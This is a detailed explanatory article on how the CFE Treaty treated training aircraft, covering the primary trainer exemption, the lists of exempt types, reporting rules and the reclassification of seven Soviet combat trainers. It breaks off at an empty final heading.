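# Trainer Aircraft in the CFE Treaty: The Primary Trainer Exemption and the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification

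## Why training aircraft were disputed in the CFE Treaty

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings on the heavy non-nuclear weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The treaty has since collapsed, but its aircraft rules remain a detailed example of how rival states can exempt dual-purpose equipment from a limit.

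Training aircraft were hard for the negotiators to classify. Student pilots start on light, simple aircraft that few people would consider weapons, but later move to two-seat versions of fighters, which can often carry guns, missiles or bombs much as the single-seat versions do. The decision about which trainers counted as combat aircraft affected how many jets each side would have to scrap.

### What the treaty limited

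NATO and the Warsaw Pact held fruitless talks on troop numbers in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989. One obstacle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology*, was that they never agreed how many soldiers the Pact had. In 1976 the Pact put its ground forces at 815,000 and NATO put them at 956,000. The new talks, which opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989, concentrated on equipment. In the treaty's preamble, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the signatories committed themselves to a stable balance of forces at lower levels and gave high priority to ending the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action in Europe.

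Sixteen NATO members (the Group of 16) and six Warsaw Pact members (the Group of 6) signed the CFE Treaty. The six were Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. According to FAS, French negotiators persuaded the others to write "group of States Parties" instead of naming the alliances, so that each state carried its own obligations while the ceilings still applied to each bloc as a whole.

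The limits applied only within the "area of application", the signatories' European land territory, including islands, from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. In the Soviet Union, the area ended at the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. It included only part of Turkey. American and Canadian equipment counted when it was in Europe.

The treaty set ceilings on five categories of weapon. The table shows these ceilings alongside the holdings each group declared at signature, using figures from FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter from a US official history.

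| Category | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for any one state | NATO holdings, 1990 | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

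Article II of the treaty separates equipment "limited by" the treaty from equipment "subject to" it, and the trainer rules depend on the difference. Equipment limited by the treaty falls into one of the five categories and counts against a ceiling. Equipment subject to the treaty includes the same five categories plus other items, such as unarmed transport helicopters, primary trainer aircraft and unarmed trainer aircraft. States had to report these additional items to one another, and inspectors might look at them, but primary and unarmed trainers did not count toward a state's limit on combat aircraft.

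States over their limits had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force in 1992 to reduce their equipment. Article VIII gave them four ways to remove a combat aircraft from the count. They could destroy it, put it on static display, use it for instruction on the ground, or reclassify it as an unarmed trainer. Reclassification was open only to certain models of combat trainer, but it was the one method that let the owner keep flying the aircraft.

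### The aircraft ceilings

Each group could hold 6,800 combat aircraft in the area of application, and no single state could hold more than 5,150. This second limit came from what negotiators called the sufficiency rule, which was meant to keep any one country to about a third of all the equipment in Europe. A White House fact sheet, the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, described this rule as the provision that constrained Soviet forces most. The negotiators applied it loosely to aircraft, since 5,150 is about 38 per cent of the combined total of 13,600 and a third would have been about 4,530.

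Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery had regional limits as well as overall ones, in zones that widened outward from Germany and its neighbours. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) explains that the zones were meant to stop either alliance from massing weapons near the line between them. Aircraft had no regional limits, which FAS attributes to their mobility and range. They can move so far and so fast that limiting where they are based would achieve little. The limits on aircraft therefore depended entirely on the overall totals, and so on the definition of a combat aircraft.

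### Capability or mission

NATO's opening proposal in March 1989 covered tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, but not aircraft. The Warsaw Pact wanted the treaty to cover only some aircraft, and in May 1989 it proposed a ceiling of 1,500 "tactical strike aircraft" for each side. A week later President George H.W. Bush persuaded a NATO summit to go further. The alliance offered for the first time to negotiate over all land-based combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals, according to a statement in the American Presidency Project archive. Each side would cut its aircraft to 15 per cent below NATO's existing level.

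On 13 July NATO proposed a figure of 5,700 aircraft and a definition of which aircraft counted. William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, gave the definition in a written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 December 1989 vol 163 c497W* (1989). It covered any land-based aircraft of a type that was built or later converted to drop bombs, launch missiles, fire guns or use any other weapon, and every version of such a type that had since taken on another military role. A type was excluded only if no combat variant of it was in service in Europe with the owner's alliance.

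Under this definition, a two-seat trainer based on a fighter counted the same as the fighter. Waldegrave confirmed that NATO's total, about 6,700, now included aircraft in storage and versions modified for purposes such as training, which an earlier NATO publication had left out. In Hansard's *HC Deb 15 January 1990 vol 165 cc55-6W* (1990), he added that the total included the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. He said the main reason for the wider count was to make verification more workable. An inspector who counts every jet of a given type does not have to work out which are for training and which are for combat.

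The Warsaw Pact's draft, by contrast, covered only combat aircraft "of front/tactical aviation", meaning roughly the air units that would fight alongside armies at the front. *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser 1990), a report for the US Department of Energy, printed the two sides' texts next to each other. The Pact's text listed bombers, ground-attack aircraft, tactical fighters, and reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft. A separate working paper excluded the interceptors that defended national territory. The Pact's position also exempted trainers and land-based naval aircraft. The naval aircraft were eventually covered by a separate political declaration outside the treaty's ceilings.

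Soviet negotiators argued that interceptors and trainers had no offensive mission because they did not support ground forces. This was a reasonable starting point, since the stated purpose of the talks was to prevent surprise attack and large-scale offensives. Soviet officials also said they needed interceptors to protect missile silos against Western bombers, cruise missiles and carrier-based aircraft, and the talks did not cover NATO's carriers. The Pact was willing to freeze its interceptors at about 1,800 if NATO accepted limits on the forces those interceptors were meant to stop.

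Each category of aircraft that the Pact managed to exclude would also reduce the number of jets it had to give up. The Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to preserve that lead. Soviet negotiators said that NATO could build up to the Pact's level if it wanted equal numbers. NATO wanted both sides to finish with the same total, which would have required the Soviet Union to get rid of many serviceable aircraft, and the Soviet High Command refused.

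NATO replied that an air force can change an aircraft's mission. It can order a training squadron to fly combat sorties or use an armed interceptor against other targets. NATO negotiators feared that any exclusion by mission would, in the words of FAS, "sanction a legal hiding place". They had a recent example in the Soviet Union, which had moved some 500 aircraft from ground-based units to the navy and then argued that the treaty did not apply to them.

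NATO had the stronger argument on armed two-seaters, because an inspector can check for a gun or a bomb rack but not for an intention. But the capability test also covered some simple training aircraft that carry light weapons, and nobody thought that these threatened an invasion. NATO acknowledged this on 22 February 1990, when it proposed to leave primary trainers out of the ceilings on condition that their owners added no new armament. In the same paper, it made the Pact an offer on interceptors. Each side could have 500 under a separate ceiling, in addition to 4,700 combat aircraft in the main category, of which no country could hold more than 2,820. The allowance was small compared with the Pact's 1,800 interceptors. Even if the Soviet Union had taken all 500, it would have had to come down to 3,320 aircraft, and it declared 6,445 to its treaty partners that November.

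### The Soviet offer to disarm trainers

The idea of reclassification seems to have come from Moscow. On 16 May 1990 the CC CPSU Politburo (1990), the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, approved instructions for talks with the US Secretary of State, James Baker. The Soviet side was to hold to a ceiling of 4,700 tactical aircraft and medium bombers for each alliance. It was also to say that it would disarm most of its combat trainers, in stages over several years, and reclassify them as plain trainers. A further 500 could keep their weapons but would count towards the ceiling, which would rise to 5,200 to include them. The Soviet side would exchange information on combat trainers and allow on-site inspections of them. It would suggest leaving interceptors to a second round of negotiations.

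NATO's February offer and the Soviet instructions of May both add up to 5,200 aircraft for each alliance, 4,700 plus 500. NATO meant the 500 for interceptors, while Moscow wanted them for armed trainers and wanted its interceptors left out of the count. If 500 was the minority of the Pact's combat trainers that would stay armed, the Pact must have had more than 1,000 in all, so their treatment mattered a good deal to the totals.

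The offer changed the argument over trainers because NATO would no longer have to trust Soviet claims about an aircraft's mission. A trainer would be excluded from the count because its weapons had been removed, which inspectors could check. In effect, the Soviet side had accepted NATO's test of capability and proposed to meet it by modifying the aircraft.

The National Security Archive's *Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) describes the instructions as an attempt to limit further concessions by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the six officials who signed the covering memo. Baker made little progress in Moscow that week. "The going is slow on CFE", he cabled to Bush, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting*, though he thought he might have made some headway with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard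 Shevardnadze. A month later, on 15 June, the British defence minister Alan Clark told Parliament that there was still no agreement on either the definition or the number of combat aircraft, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 June 1990 vol 174 cc379-80W* (1990).

### The October 1990 compromise

By September the dispute seemed serious enough that Baker suggested in an interview that combat aircraft might be left out of the treaty and negotiated later. He and Shevardnadze met in New York late that month to settle the remaining questions. By early October they had agreed to limit each country to 5,150 combat aircraft in the area of application, a figure that FAS describes as the Soviet High Command's minimum. They took this limit to their allies, and the negotiators in Vienna approved it. On 15 October the negotiators then agreed on a limit of 6,800 combat aircraft for each group.

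Both sides could accept the result. NATO got equal ceilings and did not have to scrap any aircraft, since its declared 5,939 left it room for 861 more. The Group of 6 had to remove 1,572. The Soviet Union could keep 5,150 of its 6,445, or about 80 per cent, far more than NATO's February proposal would have allowed. If the Soviet Union kept its full allowance, the other five members of its group would have 1,650 aircraft to share, fewer than the 1,927 they had declared.

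The final definition borrowed from both drafts. The phrase "armed and equipped to engage targets" is close to the Pact's wording, and the inclusion of versions that perform "other military functions" comes from NATO's. Interceptors received neither an exemption nor a separate ceiling. Primary trainers were excluded, as NATO had offered in February. Combat trainers counted, but a state could remove some of them from the count by disarming them, as the Politburo had proposed in May.

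The negotiators changed the Soviet scheme in one important respect. The May instructions set a number for the trainers that would remain armed but not for those that would be disarmed. The protocol instead counted armed trainers as combat aircraft, with no separate limit, and capped the disarmed ones at 550. This fits NATO's old fear that states could hide combat aircraft in an exempt category. If a state could secretly rearm its exempt trainers, the cap would limit how many combat aircraft it could gain that way.

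This is an inference from the texts, because no negotiating record or memoir has come to light that shows when the delegations agreed on the trainer provisions or what persuaded them. Judging by Clark's answer and the date of the signing, they agreed on the definition between mid-June and 19 November 1990. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, and Lynn Hansen, a member of the US delegation, discussed the talks in interviews in FAS's *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*. Neither mentioned trainers, though Grinevsky recalled fierce opposition from the Soviet military and Hansen described writing the last parts of the inspection protocol.

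The settlement left three classes of training aircraft, each with its own legal position:

| Class | What it is | Does it count against the aircraft ceilings? | Must the owner report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary trainer aircraft | An aircraft designed and built for primary flying training, with at most the limited armament needed for basic weapons training | No | Yes |
| Combat-capable trainer aircraft | A two-seat version of a combat aircraft, used for training | Yes, unless the owner reclassifies it | Yes |
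| Unarmed trainer aircraft | A combat-capable trainer of a listed model, certified as having no weapon, electronic-warfare or reconnaissance equipment | No | Yes |

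## How the treaty exempted primary trainers

The treaty exempts primary trainers in the last sentence of Article II(1)(K), which excludes them from the term "combat aircraft". In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, the article defines a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing or variable-geometry (swing-wing) aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns, cannons or "other weapons of destruction". The definition also covers any model or version of such an aircraft that performs another military function, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare.

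The negotiators made the first part of the definition very broad. According to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate with an official commentary, "other weapons of destruction" was meant to cover future weapons that fire no projectile at all. The clause on other military functions stopped states from removing a fighter from the count by replacing its guns with cameras. A light jet trainer with a pair of bomb racks would also fit this part of the definition. The last sentence of the definition exempts it, but only if it counts as a primary trainer.

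The treaty's closest thing to a definition of a primary trainer is in the Protocol on Existing Types, which names the equipment the treaty covers. None of the 21 lettered paragraphs of definitions in Article II covers primary trainers. Section II, paragraph 3 of the protocol lists the exempt aircraft under a heading that describes them as "designed and constructed for primary flying training" and allows them only the limited armament capability that pupils need for basic practice in delivering weapons. US officials called this heading a "working definition" in a commentary that the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII* reproduces. The heading is binding because Article I makes every protocol an integral part of the treaty.

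### Two tests without numbers

The working definition contains two tests, one of design purpose and one of armament, and an aircraft has to pass both.

An aircraft's design purpose does not change when its owner gives it a new job. A fighter therefore fails the test even if an air force moves it to a flying school, and lending a trainer to a combat wing does not disqualify it. NATO found this test easier to accept than the Warsaw Pact's proposal to exclude aircraft by mission for this reason.

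The designers' intentions are hard to prove. The protocol does not specify any document or physical feature as evidence, and manufacturers commonly offered jet trainers as light attack aircraft as well from the start. The word "primary" does not help much either. Air forces use the British Hawk and the supersonic American T-38, both on the exempt list, for advanced training, after pupils have learned to fly on something simpler. Every aircraft on the list is a jet, although most pupils begin on propeller-driven trainers. In practice, "primary trainer" seems to have meant a jet built as a trainer rather than adapted from a fighter.

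The armament test concerns what an aircraft can carry, even if it is currently unarmed. It allows only the capability "necessary for basic training in weapon delivery techniques", which could mean two small practice bombs or a gun pod and several rocket launchers, depending on how an air force teaches. The negotiators set no maximum bomb load, number of pylons or gun calibre, and they did not rule out guided missiles by name.

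The negotiators did use numbers for ground equipment. A tracked vehicle is a battle tank if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres. Artillery starts at a calibre of 100 millimetres. According to the White House, the negotiators worked out the tank figures to decide which existing vehicles belonged on the list. They also gave the general description of a tank priority over the figures. If a state later built a tank with a smaller but more capable gun, the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing body, could change the figures to include it.

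The treaty set no such figures for combat aircraft or primary trainers, so neither a state with a new trainer nor a suspicious neighbour could settle the aircraft's status from a data sheet. The final wording also omits the freeze on new armament that NATO had proposed in February 1990. An owner could add weapons as long as the aircraft's armament was still equipment for basic training.

### The lists and the type rule

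Because these tests were so loose, an aircraft's classification depended mostly on the lists. The protocol prints each list in two unlabeled columns. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US officials explained that the left column generally covers NATO's equipment and the right column the Warsaw Pact's, although the 22 signatories never formally agreed on this.

| Group | Exempt primary trainers at signature |
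|---|---|
| Group of 16 (NATO) | T-2, T-33/CT-133, T-37, T-38, Hawk, Jet Provost, Alpha Jet E, Fouga, MB-326, PD-808, C-101 Aviojet, L-39 |
| Group of 6 (Warsaw Pact) | I-22, IAR-99, L-29, L-39, TS-11 |

The L-39, a Czechoslovak jet, is in both columns because Germany had taken over East Germany's equipment at unification six weeks before the signing. The strangest entry is the PD-808, a small Italian business jet that the Italian air force used mainly for transport, radio calibration and electronic warfare. It hardly seems designed for primary flying training, which suggests that the negotiators did not apply the heading very strictly to each aircraft.

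The list of combat aircraft is much longer, with 32 entries for NATO and 23 for the Warsaw Pact. A sentence known as the type rule follows it: "All models or versions of an existing type" on the list count as combat aircraft of that type. The rule kept the lists short because the negotiators could write "F-16" once and cover every variant, including the two-seat ones that air forces use for training.

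The type rule also removed most arguments about what a particular aircraft could do. US officials illustrated this with the BTR-40, a Soviet armoured personnel carrier. The treaty exempts certain "look-alikes", vehicles that resemble troop carriers but cannot carry an infantry squad, and lists them by version. One command version of the BTR-40 is on that list, but every other version counts, even one that cannot serve as a troop carrier.

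The rule is stricter still for combat aircraft, because it has no exception for listed look-alikes. A two-seat version of a listed fighter counts even if nobody ever armed it, unless it is one of the few models that the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification allowed states to remove. This suited NATO, which had argued for counting whole types.

No type rule follows the list of primary trainers. This omission matters when a manufacturer turns a trainer into a more dangerous aircraft. In the 1980s, British Aerospace developed a single-seat fighter, the Hawk 200, from the Hawk trainer. If the type rule had applied to the exempt list, a state could have bought Hawk 200s and claimed they were exempt as versions of the Hawk. Without the rule, the state would have had to argue that a single-seat fighter met the working definition, and that argument would have failed.

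### Aircraft close to the line

Several aircraft on the exempt list are closely related to aircraft on the combat list. The table shows the usual weapons of each, with two versions of the L-39 for comparison.

| Aircraft | Treaty status | Guns | Other weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-5 | Counted | Two 20 mm cannon in the nose of the single-seat versions | Bombs and rockets under the wings, air-to-air missiles at the wingtips |
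| T-38 | Exempt | None on the standard trainer | None on the standard trainer; practice bombs and rockets on a weapons-training version |
| Alpha Jet A | Counted | One 27 mm cannon in a pod under the fuselage | Bombs and rockets on four underwing pylons |
| Alpha Jet E | Exempt | One 30 mm cannon in a pod under the fuselage, when fitted | Bombs and rockets on four underwing pylons |
| MB-339 | Counted | Two 30 mm cannon in underwing pods, when fitted | Bombs and rockets on six underwing pylons |
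| MB-326 | Exempt | None on the basic trainer; gun pods on armed versions | None on the basic trainer; six underwing pylons on armed versions |
| L-39C | Exempt, listed as "L-39" | None | Light bombs and rockets on two underwing pylons |
| L-39ZA | Exempt, listed as "L-39" | One twin-barrelled 23 mm cannon under the fuselage | Bombs and rockets on four underwing pylons |

The F-5 and the T-38 are easy to classify. The American company Northrop developed both from the same design in the 1950s, and they look very much alike. But the F-5 is a fighter with built-in guns, while the standard T-38 is a trainer with no weapons or pylons. The F-5 therefore counts and the T-38 is exempt, whether the test is purpose or armament. Their different names also helped, because the T-38 would have counted under the type rule if Northrop had sold it as a version of the F-5.

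The Alpha Jet is harder to classify. France and West Germany developed it together, but the French wanted a trainer, the E (for *école*, or school), and the Germans wanted a light attack aircraft, the A. Both versions have the same basic airframe, the same number of pylons and a similar gun. The German version is more effective in an attack because it has better navigation and weapon-aiming equipment, but the working definition doesn't cover accuracy. A French Alpha Jet with a cannon pod and four loaded pylons carries much more than a pupil needs for basic practice.

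The negotiators listed the Alpha Jet by version. They put "Alpha Jet A" on the combat list, so that the type rule covered only German-style aircraft, and "Alpha Jet E" on the exempt list. If the combat list had just said "Alpha Jet", as it said "F-16" and "Tornado", France would have had to count its training fleet.

Design purpose does not explain why the treaty treated the two Italian aircraft differently. Aermacchi designed the MB-326 as a trainer and then developed the MB-339 from it as a replacement trainer, and Italy taught its pilots on both. Armament could explain the difference, since the basic MB-326 had no weapons and the MB-339 had six pylons from the outset. However, Aermacchi had also sold armed versions of the MB-326 with six pylons, and the list exempts the "MB-326" without distinguishing between armed and unarmed versions.

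The armed version of the L-39 makes it hard to argue that the exemption was based on armament. The Czechoslovak company Aero built the L-39C as a plain trainer and the L-39ZA for both training and light attack. The L-39ZA, which Czechoslovakia and Romania flew, has four pylons and a cannon under its belly. If the MB-339 has more than the "limited armament capability" of a primary trainer, the L-39ZA surely does too. Yet the treaty counts the MB-339 and exempts the L-39, which it lists without a variant letter.

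The negotiators probably accepted the whole L-39 family as exempt as it stood in 1990, including the L-39ZA. In the lists, they separated the armed version of the Alpha Jet from the training version, but they chose not to do the same for the L-39. Still, no type rule protects the L-39ZA, so a state could have claimed that this version failed the armament test and was therefore a combat aircraft that had never been exempt.

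Capability therefore explains the clearest pair, and bargaining or the owner's preference probably explains the rest. The ceilings on combat aircraft may have been a motive. NATO was below its ceiling, so Italy could put the MB-339 on the combat list with little disadvantage to the alliance. The Warsaw Pact was over its ceiling, so each armed trainer on the combat list would have added to the number of aircraft it had to remove. The delegations may also simply have accepted each owner's description of its aircraft where the numbers were small.

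### What owners still had to report

Exempt aircraft were still "subject to" the treaty, so states had to account for them. Each state sent the others an annual report by 15 December, correct as of the following 1 January. For every air force unit with primary trainers, the report gave the unit's name, its peacetime location with coordinates and the number of trainers it held. Units at division level or below broke the number down by type. The reporting requirement covered even flying schools that had no combat aircraft. States also reported the trainers at military airfields and training establishments, and inspectors could see them during visits to declared sites.

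The protocol required a naval unit to report its primary trainers if it also held equipment in one of the five limited categories, but not if it had only trainers. The UK's Ministry of Defence (2017) left naval equipment out of its published figures for exempt categories, on the grounds that no numerical limit applied to it and only some of it had to be reported.

In Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, states also exchanged photographs and technical data for every listed type. The photographs had to be black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres with side, front and top views, and the aircraft had to fill at least 80 per cent of the frame in one direction. A measuring rod with alternating black and white half-metre sections had to stand beside it for scale. One aircraft could represent a whole type, and an owner had to photograph another version only if it looked significantly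 different from outside. The cannon under an L-39ZA would presumably have counted as such a difference.

For a combat aircraft, the technical data consisted only of the type and its national name. For a primary trainer, the state also had to give the "type of armaments, if any". States therefore had to disclose more about the weapons on their exempt aircraft than about those on their fighters. This makes sense, because a fighter counts whatever it carries, while a trainer's exemption depends partly on its armament. But a state had to give only the type of armament, so it could write "bombs and rockets" without giving the weight of the load or the number of pylons. The protocol also made each state responsible only for its own data, and a state that agreed to the lists did not endorse the data other states had supplied.

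When a new type of primary trainer, or a new version of a listed type, entered service in the area of application, the state that owned it had to notify all the other parties and send them the same data and photographs. The duty applies to equipment that meets a definition in Article II or that "falls under a category listed in this Protocol". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the second phrase was necessary because primary trainers and unarmed transport helicopters had a category but no formal definition. States did not have to give notice of aircraft they kept outside the area.

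Within 60 days of a notification, the states had to begin updating the lists in the Joint Consultative Group. Under Article II, such updates are not amendments to the treaty, so the 22 states did not have to ratify them. The updates did require consensus, so any state could block an addition to the exempt list.

The treaty does not specify how to treat a new trainer while such an objection stands. In commentary on the general counting rule, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, US officials argued that equipment of a limited type counts unless an exception clearly applies, and that a state claiming an exception has the burden of proof. Under that view, the owner of a new armed trainer would have to count it until the other states agreed that it was exempt. The owner could reply that the working definition already exempted the aircraft, whether or not it was listed.

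Some of the reporting duties that made changes in combat aircraft easy to follow did not apply to primary trainers. A state had to tell the others within five days if a unit's holdings in a limited category changed by 10 per cent or more. Each year, it also had to report how many limited items had entered or left service and how many had moved into or out of the area. Primary trainers were reported only in the annual count, so a state that doubled its trainer fleet in January with aircraft of a type already on the list could wait until December to report the change.

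### No ceiling on numbers

The treaty set no limit on primary trainers, either for an alliance or for a single state. Other exemptions for military aircraft had numerical limits. The Soviet Union could exclude 100 Mi-24 helicopters from its count if it had equipped them for reconnaissance, spotting or chemical, biological or radiological sampling. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990), the signatories promised that no state would keep more than 400 land-based combat naval aircraft in the area. Disarmed combat trainers had a cap of 550. For primary trainers, the negotiators relied entirely on the working definition and the list.

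The Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2015) shows how this worked for Britain. Its figures cover aircraft in the United Kingdom, Germany, Cyprus and Gibraltar on 1 January of each year.

| Year | Hawk | Jet Provost | All primary trainers | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 127 | 27 | 154 | 452 |
| 2009 | 125 | 27 | 152 | 434 |
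| 2010 | 127 | 27 | 154 | 417 |
| 2011 | 133 | 26 | 159 | 411 |
| 2012 | 138 | 27 | 165 | 404 |
| 2013 | 139 | 26 | 165 | 324 |
| 2014 | 138 | 8 | 146 | 315 |
| 2015 | 103 | 7 | 110 | 311 |

Between 2009 and 2013, the number of primary trainers Britain declared rose by 13, while its number of combat aircraft fell by 110. The treaty did not require Britain to get permission for the additional trainers or scrap anything in return, and they did not count against its allowance. By 2013 it had about one primary trainer for every two combat aircraft. If trainers had counted, its declared total that year would have been 489 instead of 324.

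The trainer fleet soon shrank, and from 2007 to 2017 it fell by 43 per cent, close to the 46 per cent fall in combat aircraft, according to the Ministry of Defence. Budgets and training needs evidently kept the numbers down without the treaty. The totals overstate the number of usable aircraft. The Royal Air Force stopped flying the Jet Provost in 1993, so the 27 that Britain declared in 2008 were presumably airframes for teaching on the ground. The Hawks could fly, and some could carry missiles in wartime, but they were counted in the same way as the Jet Provosts.

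### Whether a build-up would justify withdrawal

A state worried by a neighbour's growing trainer fleet might have looked to Article XIX(3), which lets a party withdraw if another party increases its holdings of certain weapons so much that it poses "an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in the area. At first sight the provision seems to fit exempt aircraft, since it deals with equipment "outside the scope of the limitations of this Treaty".

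The right does not apply to primary trainers because it covers only the treaty's five categories of weapon, "as defined in Article II". Under Article II, a primary trainer is not a combat aircraft. A state can therefore acquire any number of them without increasing its holdings of combat aircraft as the treaty defines them.

This reading still leaves the provision something to cover. Although combat aircraft are limited by definition, many fall outside the limits without being trainers. The ceilings apply only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so they don't cover a Soviet fighter based in Siberia. Article III also excludes aircraft awaiting export or used only for research and development, and the signatories put land-based naval aircraft under a separate declaration. A large increase in any of these could threaten the balance in Europe, and Article XIX(3) makes good sense as a safeguard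 against it.

A state might instead argue that its neighbour had armed its trainers so heavily that they were no longer primary trainers. If that were true, the aircraft would become combat aircraft under Article II, and those in the area would count against the ceilings. Article XIX(3) still would not apply, because they would no longer be "outside the scope of the limitations". The complaint would be that the neighbour had miscounted its aircraft or broken its limit. The Joint Consultative Group was responsible for considering such complaints, along with any "possible circumvention" of the treaty.

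The status of unarmed trainers, the disarmed versions of combat aircraft, is more ambiguous. The last sentence of Article II(1)(K) excludes primary trainers but does not mention unarmed ones. Unarmed trainers are versions of listed fighters, and the type rule treats all such versions as combat aircraft. On that reading, they are combat aircraft outside the limits, and a large enough increase in their number could trigger the right to withdraw. However, Article II lists unarmed trainers separately from combat aircraft when it sets out the equipment subject to the treaty. The question had little practical importance because the cap of 550 prevented a large increase.

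A state facing a mass of armed primary trainers could still have withdrawn from the treaty under Article XIX(2). That paragraph allows a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It does not restrict those events to particular kinds of equipment. The state would have had to explain its reasons to the other parties, but not to show that a trainer was a combat aircraft.

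## Which combat trainers could be reclassified, and how many

The Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification made an exception to the type rule for two-seat versions of combat aircraft, but only for a few old Soviet models and for a little over three years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) listed this among the treaty's "special exemptions", separately from the outright exemption for primary trainers.

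### The seven models

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*, as transcribed by the Federation of American Scientists, lists seven eligible aircraft. The U in each name stands for the Russian word for "training".

| Name in the protocol | Parent aircraft | Parent first flew | The two-seat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-15U | MiG-15, a fighter of the Korean War period | 1947 | Usually kept one gun |
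| UIL-28 (better known as the Il-28U) | Il-28, a light jet bomber | 1948 | Second pilot's cockpit in the nose, where the bomber had its navigator |
| MiG-21U | MiG-21, a light supersonic fighter | 1955 | No built-in gun, but pylons for a small load of weapons |
| Su-15U | Su-15, an interceptor for the defence of Soviet territory | 1962 | No radar; a later version could fire heat-seeking missiles |
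| MiG-25U | MiG-25, a very fast interceptor and reconnaissance aircraft | 1964 | Second cockpit in the nose, in place of the radar or cameras |
| Su-17U | Su-17, a swing-wing ground-attack aircraft | 1966 | Kept a cannon and underwing pylons |
| MiG-23U | MiG-23, a swing-wing fighter | 1967 | Kept a cannon and underwing pylons |

The protocol calls these "specific models or versions", but the names are less specific than that. For example, the Soviet air force had the MiG-25PU for interceptor pilots and the MiG-25RU for reconnaissance pilots, and the protocol's "MiG-25U" presumably covers both.

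The delegations negotiated the list without a formal definition. According to US officials' commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, they started from a general understanding that a two-cockpit version of a single-cockpit aircraft could be a candidate. This excluded aircraft such as the Su-24 bomber, whose ordinary version already seats two.

NATO members flew many aircraft that fitted the description but listed none of them. According to the US commentary, NATO air forces generally trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16, which were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm. The Warsaw Pact's candidates were versions of older aircraft with "only limited combat capability" and were more useful for training than for fighting. The commentary adds that Germany might have inherited some of them from East Germany.

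This explanation works for the F-16 but not for all of NATO's fleet. In 1990 some members still flew two-seat versions of the F-104 and the Hunter, both designs from the early 1950s, and neither was too valuable to disarm. More likely, NATO was already below its ceiling and would have gained nothing by disarming trainers. Geography also reduced its need to disarm them. Koulik and Kokoski point out that NATO kept large numbers of combat-capable trainers in the United States and Canada, outside the area of application, while most of the Pact's training bases were inside it.

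In the spring of 1990 James Woolsey, the chief US negotiator in Vienna, had also given a less reassuring account of the Soviet trainers. He described combat-capable trainers as essentially two-seat versions of single-seat combat aircraft, giving the MiG-23 as an example. He said they could be used in combat, though the weight of the extra cockpit might shorten their range very slightly. FlightGlobal's *MiG-21 Fishbed*, a directory of Soviet fighters, describes the MiG-23U as an "operational trainer" with the same type of radar as the MiG-21.

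The two accounts served different purposes. Woolsey spoke while NATO was still arguing that trainers should count, and the commentary accompanied a request for the Senate to approve a treaty under which some would not. Woolsey's description seems more accurate for the MiG-23U and the Su-17U, and the commentary's for the MiG-25U, whose second cockpit had replaced its radar.

### Two-seaters that stayed in the count

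The newest Soviet trainers, the two-seat versions of the MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters and the Su-25 attack aircraft, were not eligible for reclassification and counted as combat aircraft even if disarmed. Their parent aircraft first flew between 1975 and 1977, at least eight years after the parent aircraft of any eligible trainer.

Eligibility followed age more closely than armament. The MiG-29 trainer was not eligible, although it had no radar and was not obviously more dangerous than the eligible MiG-23U. It did keep its gun and could fire heat-seeking missiles. But age does not fully explain the list. The British government's edition of the treaty, FCDO (1993), lists the Su-7 and the Yak-28 as combat aircraft. Both were older than the Su-17, whose trainer was eligible, yet their own two-seat training versions were not, perhaps because so few were left that nobody asked to include them.

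Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland all flew two-seat versions of the Su-22, the export version of the Su-17. These trainers were very similar to the Su-17U, which the Soviet Union could reclassify. On the wording of the treaty, the Soviet Union's allies could not reclassify theirs, because the combat list has separate entries for the Su-17 and the Su-22. Under the type rule, every version of the Su-22 counts as an Su-22, and the protocol lists no Su-22U.

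An ally could have argued that "Su-17U" was a loose label covering the export model, as "MiG-25U" covered two different trainers. The separate entries make this a weak argument, and no published record shows any state making it or how the four countries treated these aircraft in practice. The four countries may not have wanted to disarm these aircraft. Most of their Su-22s dated from the 1980s, so the US explanation for NATO's F-16s could also apply to them.

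### Why the list was closed

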